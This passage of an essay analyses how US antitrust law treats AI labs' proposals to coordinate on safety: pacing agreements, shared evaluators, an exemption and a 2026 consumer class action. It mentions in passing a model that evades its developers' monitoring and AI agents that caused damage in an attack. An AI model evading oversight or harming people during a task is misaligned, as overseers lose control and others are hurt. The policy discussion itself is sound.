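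Evaluators could also become a bottleneck. If a lab needed their approval to release a model, they would be in a position like that of the arbitrator Cowen and Sutter imagined ruling against Young Guns. Even if the evaluators were unbiased, a newcomer would have to wait if the established labs had booked most of the few qualified teams.

The American Conservative suspects bias as well. It points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company instead expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even so, a firm that builds a large business around one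 lab has a reason to keep that lab happy. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the labs still choose who evaluates them, and Anthropic concedes there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Shared information is the weakest of the three barriers when it concerns danger. If members of the Frontier Model Forum refused to warn an outsider about a vulnerability, the outsider's model would be easier to misuse. But if that model did serious harm, the members would also face the public anger and new rules. Passing on a warning takes almost no effort, so by Caplan's test each member has its own reason to do it. Members have no such reason to share with outsiders their test results on unreleased models or their methods of training safer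 models more cheaply. A newcomer shut out of that exchange would have to work out for itself what the members learn from one another.

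## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on for safety

Unlike a network of protection agencies, AI labs have to obey antitrust law. The main American rule on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department, state attorneys general and customers can all enforce it in court. A customer who wins recovers three times what the violation cost her.

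### Two ways to judge an agreement

Taken literally, section 1 would forbid almost any contract, since a baker who promises all his loaves to one café can no longer sell them to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight describe the two tests courts use to identify them.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, including price-fixing, bid-rigging, dividing up a market and bare agreements to restrict output. Once a plaintiff proves that firms made such an agreement, the firms lose, whatever their reasons and whether or not it did any harm. The ten bakers who agreed to charge $3 a loaf could not defend themselves by proving that $3 was a fair price.

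Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a case about the terms the card company imposed on shops, the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

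The choice of test usually decides the case, and competitors are more likely to get the milder test, the rule of reason, if they need each other to offer their product. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that it "ordinarily" condemned limits on output outright. It applied the rule of reason to the NCAA because member schools need each other to stage games, but the NCAA still lost. Protection agencies could make the same argument for agreeing on a common court. AI labs cannot easily make it for a pacing agreement, because each lab can build and sell a model without its rivals.

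### Slower development as lower output

Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is formally an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw the pause as a limit on output could condemn it without considering the labs' reasons.

The labs could object that slower development need not reduce sales. Suppose a lab uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power to train new models and 40 to answer customers' questions. If an agreement limits training to 40 units, the lab can move 20 units to answering questions and serve 50% more customers. But all of them would be using an older model than they would have had under competition. Antitrust courts treat lower quality and less innovation as harm to customers, so the extra sales would be a weak defence.

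Wording also affects how a court sees an agreement. Holland & Knight contrast labs that promise to slow down together with labs that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second agreement has a better chance in court because the labs produce something together and don't restrict competition over release dates. They might still slow down, but each would decide that for itself.

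### When safety is the defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that forbade its members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee, and if they could not agree on a fee, the client had to drop that engineer before approaching another. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

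In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, firms may argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public, because Congress had already settled that question. The Court called the Society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also thought the defence confirmed that the Society's rule was anticompetitive, since the supposed gain in safety came entirely from suppressing competition.

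The case for a pacing agreement has the same structure. The lab employees who signed the July statement wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the agreement is meant to relieve that pressure. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

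A stronger distinction is that the engineers' ban applied to every job, simple or complicated, and had no end date. A pause that begins when a model fails a test for a particular danger and ends when the developer has fixed the problem is much narrower. A court could at least check whether the restriction fitted the danger. That would help the labs only if the court applied the rule of reason and accepted safety as a benefit, and the 1978 ruling makes it doubtful that a court would accept safety as one.

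Good motives did not exempt a group of Washington lawyers from antitrust law either. In 1983 they refused to take new cases defending poor people until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have improved their clients' defence, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

### When safety is the cover

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a safety committee acted much like Cowen and Sutter's biased arbitrator. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a device that waited briefly before cutting the fuel.

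The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler safety code that most states had adopted. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and prepared a letter asking ASME about time delays. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted an answer implying that devices with time delays were unsafe. ASME sent the answer out on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

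The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that a standards body that had to pay for such abuses would do more to prevent them. If labs set up a body to test models, the ruling would give it a strong reason to keep any lab's employees from judging a rival's model.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that private safety standards can help competition when experts decide on the merits and the procedures keep members with a financial stake from biasing the result. The case involved makers of steel electrical conduit who had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a rival plastic product. The Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

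A joint safety programme can also keep its members from competing. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The carmakers had been cooperating on pollution control since the 1950s and sharing patents without charge. The government alleged that they had used the programme to agree that none of them would fit new pollution devices before the others. According to the complaint, they told Californian officials that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them a year earlier.

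Firms outside the agreement helped to break it. In 1964 California approved exhaust devices made by independent companies. This approval made such devices compulsory on 1966 models under state law, and the carmakers then managed to fit their own in time. They settled the federal case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, in October 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether the conspiracy had happened. The decree shows only what the government alleged and what the companies promised to stop.

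The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used regular technical meetings to avoid competing over cleaner diesel engines. From 2009 to 2014 they agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid injected into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust gases much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

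This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone, without price fixing, as a cartel. European law explicitly prohibits agreements that "limit or control" technical development. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

The smog and AdBlue agreements held back technology that made cars cleaner. A pacing agreement would be easier to defend because it would hold back the technology that creates the danger. The carmakers' cases more closely resemble agreements on common safety standards. Suppose labs agree to test every model for at least 30 days before release. A lab could still test for 60 days and advertise the extra care. But if all the labs privately understand that nobody will exceed 30 days, they are doing what the German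 carmakers did with their AdBlue tanks.

### The protections that exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time, anyone who later wins a suit against them can recover only actual losses instead of triple that amount.

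The act would cover labs that run a joint research programme on, say, detecting deception in models. It would not cover a pacing agreement, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that the notification procedure suits formal contracts, while researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call another lab that afternoon. The article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for a new law, so they have a reason to stress the gaps in existing ones, but this gap is real.

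Firms can also ask federal agencies in advance whether they would challenge a plan. The Justice Department states its intentions in business review letters, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber security. The procedure often takes months, too long for an urgent warning. Labs negotiating a pacing agreement could wait, but the department would have to say that it did not intend to challenge something close to a limit on output. Even with such a letter, customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

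Congress has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. Lawyers had been advising companies that warning competitors about hackers might break antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of such warnings, but companies remained uncertain because the statement did not prevent private suits or claims under state law. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gave such sharing a statutory protection that also applies in private suits.

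Labs can probably use that act to warn each other when one of them detects an ordinary attack on its computers. According to Just Security, the act does not cover the newer risks. A warning that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, or that it evades its developers' monitoring, does not concern an attack on a computer network. The protection is also temporary, since Congress originally wrote the act to expire in September 2025.

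Until late 2024 the labs could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000. Under the guidelines' two safety zones, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, or a research collaboration if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se, so the guidelines would have reassured labs that wanted to do safety research together, but not labs that wanted to agree to slow down.

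The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, and have since asked for public comments on what new ones should contain. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers, unsure what the law allows, discourage researchers from contacting other labs at all. Small companies may be the most cautious, because they have less money to spend on legal advice.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune,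 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They ask for triple damages, an order against the agreement and a jury trial.

They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it by publicly supporting it the same day. They also cite the July statement by lab employees as evidence that coordination began earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They claim that subscribers get less for their money if AI advances more slowly than it would have under competition.

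The plaintiffs complain that the labs took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Stan reports that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. They do not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence.

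#### The evidence for an agreement

Every fact in the complaint comes from a named executive's public statement or from the press. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and the plaintiffs describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

Making a real agreement in public would not make it lawful. In the early 1990s the Justice Department accused several large airlines of negotiating fares through a shared database, where each could post a future price and see whether the others matched it. The airlines settled. They had posted exact prices and dates, but the executives in September endorsed an essay, and nobody publicly agreed to a speed, a date or a penalty. The part of Amodei's plan that uses outside evaluators requires no agreement between labs.

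The plaintiffs have to get past *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors, together with a bare claim that they conspired, is not enough to proceed with a suit. Their most useful evidence is probably a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed three days after the essay that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work would support the claim if the labs were discussing how fast to develop models, but comparing security flaws would be much safer legally.

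OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic postponed its next model, and the plaintiffs could argue that both decisions resulted from the agreement. Courts give weight to behaviour that would make no sense for a firm unless its rivals had promised to do the same. Slowing down looks suspicious if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that slows alone loses by it. In an assurance game, however, a lab that has read its rivals' statements may slow because it expects them to, without any promise. The labs can also point to the security reasons each had for its own delay.

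The plaintiffs also rely on the executives' remarks about an antitrust waiver. They present Amodei's view that some safety conversations would need a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. These remarks are weak evidence of an agreement, because a careful company also asks about conduct that turns out to be lawful. If courts accepted them as proof, they would discourage firms from raising legal problems in public before acting.

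#### What subscribers may have lost

Plaintiffs who prove an agreement must still show what it cost them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the labs' agreement delayed a better model by two months, that the improvement was worth $5 a month to each subscriber, and that the class has 20 million members. Each member lost $10, for a total of $200 million. Antitrust law triples damages, bringing the total to $600 million, which is reason enough for a lab's lawyers to advise against any agreement on pace.

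The actual delay is hard to measure. Anthropic kept releasing new models that autumn, so a Claude subscriber would have to show that competition would have given her something better. She would also have to separate delays caused by an agreement from delays each lab had for its own reasons. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, they may therefore find it easier to win an order forbidding future coordination than to win damages.

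#### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave

SpaceXAI tried to split the claims against it from the rest of the case and move them to arbitration. On 27 October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Companies often put arbitration clauses in consumer contracts to keep disputes out of court, and these clauses usually rule out class actions. A subscriber who had lost $10 would be unlikely to bring a case alone, even for triple damages.

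SpaceXAI had some reason to seek separation from the others, since Lehane's remark concerned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But the judge denied its request, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026).

In June, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had separated AI companies from one another in a copyright suit, *Carreyrou v. Anthropic*. Its *Order granting motions to sever* (2026) explains that plaintiffs may sue several defendants together only if the claims arise from the same transaction or series of transactions and share a common question of law or fact, and that a judge may separate the claims even then. In copyright disputes, each company has typically done its own copying. A conspiracy claim passes the test more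 easily because it concerns one agreement that all the defendants allegedly made. The November ruling affects only how the case will proceed and does not decide whether the labs agreed to anything.

### From the safest cooperation to the most exposed

The table ranks the labs' actions and proposals by how likely they are to violate section 1. No court has ruled on any of them, so the ranking is based on the older cases.

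| What the labs do | Likely legal treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the government together for new rules | Protected | A private deal alongside the request |
| Admit evaluators, or delay a model, each on its own | No agreement, so section 1 does not apply | Signs that the labs had settled it between them |
| Warn each other about vulnerabilities and incidents | Rule of reason | Talk of release dates, prices or customers |
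| Adopt common tests | Rule of reason | A biased committee, or a standard used as a maximum |
| Hire the same evaluator, whose findings can stop every lab | Uncertain | A promise between labs to obey the findings |
| Agree on conditions for release | Uncertain, possibly illegal per se | Vague conditions, or delays longer than they require |
| Agree on a limit to the pace of development | Probably the most likely to be illegal per se | No link to a particular danger, and no end date |

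Joint lobbying is at the top because of a 1961 Supreme Court case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. Railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers, and the Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek legislation together, even if they aim to harm a rival.

Sharing warnings should be nearly as safe, but the labs have been cautious even there. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members were conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation, which here means training a model on answers extracted from a rival's model without permission. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

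A 1925 Supreme Court case suggests that labs could go further. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, the Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about builders who used contracts to obtain more cement than they were entitled to. Each maker still decided for itself whom to supply, as in Caplan's self-interested boycott of customers who pay with bad cheques. Labs could likewise tell each other which accounts appear to be copying their models and leave each lab to decide whether to close them. An agreement to close those accounts would be harder to defend, and an agreement to delay releases to prevent copying would resemble a limit on output.

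Delaying releases so that the government can review models raises the same difficulty. A recent executive order asked labs to voluntarily give officials 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Suppose four labs would each be willing to allow 90 days but fear losing customers during the extra 60. A mutual promise to wait would remove that fear, but Just Security expects antitrust worries to prevent one. Each lab can still offer 90 days by itself and hope that the others follow.

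Felstead considers a shared evaluator easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement to pause, because each lab signs a contract only with the evaluator. But if one lab's failed test also stops another lab's work, the contracts work much like an agreement between the labs. The evaluator would face less antitrust risk if it reported on each lab separately and let each lab decide how to respond, but the other labs could then keep working after one lab failed.

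The ranking is almost the reverse of what a pacing agreement needs to survive. Felstead points out that a pause depends on commitments, notices, checks and penalties, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that the labs had made an agreement and what its terms were.

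## Exemption, public supervision or no agreement

The government could remove this conflict by exempting pacing agreements from antitrust law. It could instead set the limits itself, or leave each lab to decide alone how fast to go.

### What the labs and their allies asked for

In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The American Conservative quotes him asking for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller takes this to mean permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The labs may since have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown.

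Amodei preferred regulation, but laws take time to pass, so he wanted labs to set standards together as a stopgap, "in parallel with the regulatory route", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him.

A waiver from Congress would protect more than one from an agency, because Congress can change what the law forbids, while an agency's promise not to sue would not stop private suits like the subscribers'. According to Mondaq, agency guidance may persuade a judge in such a case but cannot create a new exemption.

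The most specific proposals came a year before Amodei's essay. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggested two changes to statutes and two steps the agencies could take without Congress.

| Proposal | What labs could do | Who could still act against them |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Pause together over a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process | Anyone could sue, but courts would apply the rule of reason |
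| Exempt safety information, as the 2015 cybersecurity act does for cyber threats | Exchange information or help to deal with a frontier model risk | In one draft bill, the Justice Department and the FTC could seek an order to stop |
| Issue new agency guidelines | Do joint safety research within a stated safe harbour | Customers and states |
| Ask for a business review letter | Carry out one plan described in advance | Customers and states, and the department if it changes its mind |

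Only the first proposal, Felstead's, clearly covers a pause, and it covers less than Amodei wants. It would allow labs to restrict output in response to something like a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability. A standing limit on the rate of progress applies even when nothing has gone wrong, so it would probably fall outside his amendment.

The draft bill in the second row is the Law Reform Institute's "Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act". It would stop antitrust suits over information or assistance that labs exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk. But the two agencies could still ask a court to halt conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law. Labs would no longer fear triple damages for a phone call about a dangerous flaw, but an outside authority could step in if the labs began discussing release dates.

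Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, made the same case in Lawfare and denied that he wanted to put labs beyond antitrust scrutiny. His main claim is that legal uncertainty stops cooperation that courts would probably allow. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on the market, and he suspects that fear of regulators may be the reason. This is a guess, and labs also have commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from a rival.

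### Officials who see no need

Antitrust officials of both parties have been skeptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the labs wanted to keep rivals out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both.

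Ferguson accepts some cooperation between competitors. He voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, and aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* quotes his complaint that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". He objects to combining an exemption with regulation, and Cowen's account of cartels helps to explain why. A cartel has to stop its members from cheating and outsiders from undercutting it. An exemption would let the labs bind one another, and regulation would bind everybody else. With only one of the two, competition could return.

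A lab that sincerely fears a disaster would also want both, because it has to worry about rivals who break their promises and rivals who never made any. Ferguson's observation therefore shows that the request would suit a cartel, but not that the labs want to form one.

Other officials said that existing law was enough. Mondaq collects their statements:

- Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to the department's 2014 statement on sharing cyber threats as a model.
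- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before him, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.
- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

Europe's top antitrust enforcer went further and argued that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The July attack gives this view some support. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the intrusion, because their safeguards blocked questions about hacking, so it turned to GLM, an open model without those limits. If all labs had agreed on the same safeguards, Hugging Face might have had no model to use. But OpenAI's agents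 caused the damage while OpenAI was racing its rivals, so the attack also supports Amodei's argument.

These officials are probably right about warnings and joint tests, which are mostly what they discuss. They say much less about limiting the pace of development, which the labs say they need permission to do. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, most of the experts on a panel opposed a statutory exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One of them pointed out that weighing lost competition against safety may contradict the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers. If so, no guideline could make a pacing agreement legally safe, because a court would follow the ruling. Guidance can reassure labs about sharing warnings, but only Congress can clearly legalise a joint slowdown.

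The panel argued against involving Congress because statutes are harder to correct than guidelines when technology changes, and short-term politics may shape them. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed any exemption for the opposite reason to Kanter's, arguing that the labs had already proved they lack the incentive to protect the public and that the government should regulate them directly.

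### A cartel of incumbents

Writers on the left and right share Ferguson's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. A limit that holds every company to the same speed protects whichever is ahead, and Karpf notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

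The American Conservative compares the plan with one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices high with government help, and his plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. His ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, which supervised industry-wide codes in the 1930s. The magazine also argues that a slowdown would help loss-making labs cut their spending without being overtaken. Unlike Karpf's argument, this explains why labs behind the leader might support a slowdown.

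Its other comparison is weaker. American railways lobbied for a rule that made them publish their rates, which exposed any company that gave secret discounts. The magazine thinks embedded evaluators would make the labs similarly transparent. But every railway could see its rivals' published rates, while the METR team at Anthropic is not allowed to share what it learns with other labs. The comparison would hold if evaluators reported training plans or release dates to the whole industry.

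In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe grants that many in the industry sincerely believe in the danger, but he thinks the leading American labs are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind. The New Indian Express recalls a more general reason for suspicion, the economist George Stigler's claim half a century ago that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them.

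A post on X written on Anthropic's behalf, which The Code archived, answers that the company tries to design rules that slow the largest labs and help smaller ones. It cites SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. In the earlier example, where evaluation costs $30 million a year, such an exemption would save the newcomer half its revenue, while a company just above the threshold would spend 6% of its revenue. The reply is weaker if the newcomer grows quickly or a future Congress lowers the threshold.

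### Public rules and supervised talks

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not punish companies for obeying the government, so a public rule on pace would avoid the legal problem. So far the federal government has mostly asked for promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

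The accord is voluntary. In *United States*, Tam lists bipartisan bills in Congress that would go further, with independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down a dangerous system. None had become law by late November, but several states had acted. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

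The antitrust agencies stopped taking comments on new guidelines in May but had not issued them by the summer. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, and in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

The heads of the labs want different kinds of regulator. Axios compared their proposals in July with three existing bodies:

| Proposal | Model | Where its power would come from |
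|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves | Industry funding and federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could become a condition for selling |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An American-led forum that certifies companies and countries, with access to models and markets as leverage |

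Hassabis's body would be closest to an arbitration network. Its members would pay for it, and it could come to decide who may sell. American clearing houses had similar power over banks, and a member of ASME's boiler committee used a standard against a rival. Hassabis's body would have federal oversight, the main safeguard that those organizations lacked. Altman's forum would put pressure on outsiders by withholding access, much as Cowen and Sutter's network refuses to arbitrate with Young Guns. Under Amodei's plan, only the government could exclude anyone, which would protect newcomers from the labs but not from an agency that the labs had captured.

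Amodei's November essay set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. thezvi notes that Amodei means them as a minimum and that he opposes a broad federal override of state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* instead asks for a durable federal framework built on existing state laws and voluntary commitments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for specifying the override of state law in much more detail than the tests, danger thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

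The order in which Congress acts matters because state legislatures are a check on one another and on Washington. Cowen expected a cartel to form around a few final courts because they are easy to watch. A single federal standard would likewise give the labs one place to lobby. If Congress overrode state laws before settling the thresholds, there might be a long period with neither state laws nor federal thresholds in force.

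Supervised talks would be simpler to set up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and describe how labs could hold safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Felstead mentions a statute that might serve, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the President consult an industry about voluntary agreements for national defence, and it gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. The government would then know what the labs had agreed. But the same administration would choose the participants and supervise them, and President Trump has already rejected a slowdown.

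### Slowing down without permission

In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, David Sacks, the president's technology adviser, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" by themselves. He argued that their two companies are the frontier and that nobody else has to agree. He wrote that they already have selfish reasons to be careful, because they could owe enormous damages if their products contributed to a cyberattack and because customers dislike unpredictable models.

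Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) makes a related distinction between Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which is credible because Anthropic gives something up, and common limits, which would bind its competitors. It suggests direct remedies for July's failures, including certified test environments, rapid incident reports and full civil liability for negligent releases.

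Liability could lead labs to slow down without an agreement. In the low-risk game between two labs, racing against a slow rival wins 10 and brings a 5% chance of losing 100, so each lab races. If a lab that raced also had to pay damages of 120 after a disaster, racing against a slow rival would be worth −1, compared with 0 for slowing. If the rival raced, racing too would be worth −17.6, compared with −15 for slowing. Each lab would therefore slow whatever the other did, without needing to communicate.

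The result depends on victims being able to collect damages. If a lab could pay only 50 before going bankrupt, racing would be worth 2.5 against a slow rival and −12 against a fast one, and both labs would race again. Amodei fears an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth two trillion dollars might pay for that, but a small one could not, and nobody could pay for the worst disasters that the labs describe. Victims would also have to prove whose model did the harm. Sacks's advice is therefore best for accidents that a court can trace to a company and that the company can survive.

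He also has a good point about the order of events. If a regulator's approval protected a lab from being sued, as Sacks suspects the labs intend, regulation would weaken an existing incentive.

### Applying Cowen's dilemma

A full exemption would leave labs free to agree on output, much like agencies in a stateless society, although criminal law would still apply and Congress could repeal the exemption. It would also let labs enforce a pacing agreement by writing damages for breach into it and suing one another. Courts now generally refuse to enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law.

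In an earlier example, a lab gained $500 million by releasing a model early and lost only $50 million worth of shared warnings. A clause setting damages of more than $450 million for early release would make it wait. If the exemption were loosely worded, the same kind of clause could enforce a price agreement, which is Cowen and Sutter's paradox in legal form. An agency's promise not to sue would not help the labs enforce their agreement, because it would not change which contracts the courts uphold.

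Amodei's narrower waiver, which would cover only conversations, would help most if the labs are in an assurance game, where talks could settle what "slow" means and when it starts. Talks would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma. Evaluators who publish their findings could give the labs much of the trust in one another that they need to coordinate, without any waiver.

Even an agreement exempt from antitrust law could not bind a lab that had not signed it. A newcomer could move faster than the signatories, which limits both the harm to customers and the gain in safety. A statute would bind every lab, and so provide the power to exclude that Cowen's network had and the labs lack. Hanson's scheme for private law kept a government partly to prevent collusion. Under a statute, the government would itself limit output, and courts, elections and rival politicians would have to do the job of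 an antitrust enforcer.

Without an exemption or a statute, customers keep the benefit of competition, but the labs keep racing unless liability, reputation or fear slows them. How bad this is depends on the size of the danger, about which Sacks and Amodei disagree. People who think a disaster is unlikely will see a cartel as the larger risk, while those who expect a disaster within a year will accept some loss of competition and want terms that keep the loss small.

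### Terms that separate safety from exclusion

**Open membership.** Cowen and Sutter's network voted on whether to admit Young Guns. A safety body could instead admit any developer that meets published conditions and charge fees in proportion to revenue. If six labs split a yearly cost of $12 million equally, each would pay $2 million. The same fee would take over 3% of the revenue of a newcomer earning $60 million a year. Under proportional fees, if the members earned $100 billion in total, the newcomer would pay about $7,200.

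Some exclusion is meant to protect safety. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a group of companies access to a powerful model for finding security flaws. According to aicentral, only members can use it, and critics have asked whether the arrangement breaks section 1. Releasing such a model to everyone would help attackers. A rule that admits any firm with adequate security would keep attackers out without letting members vote on whether to admit their competitors. Conditions also need to fit different kinds of product. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a released model would shut out open-weight models, whatever their risk.

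**Independent evaluators.** Sacks doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic, and labs now choose their own evaluators. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, so that none would lose business by failing a model. Capturing evaluators would also be less worthwhile if they only reported facts and left the consequences to each lab or to a regulator.

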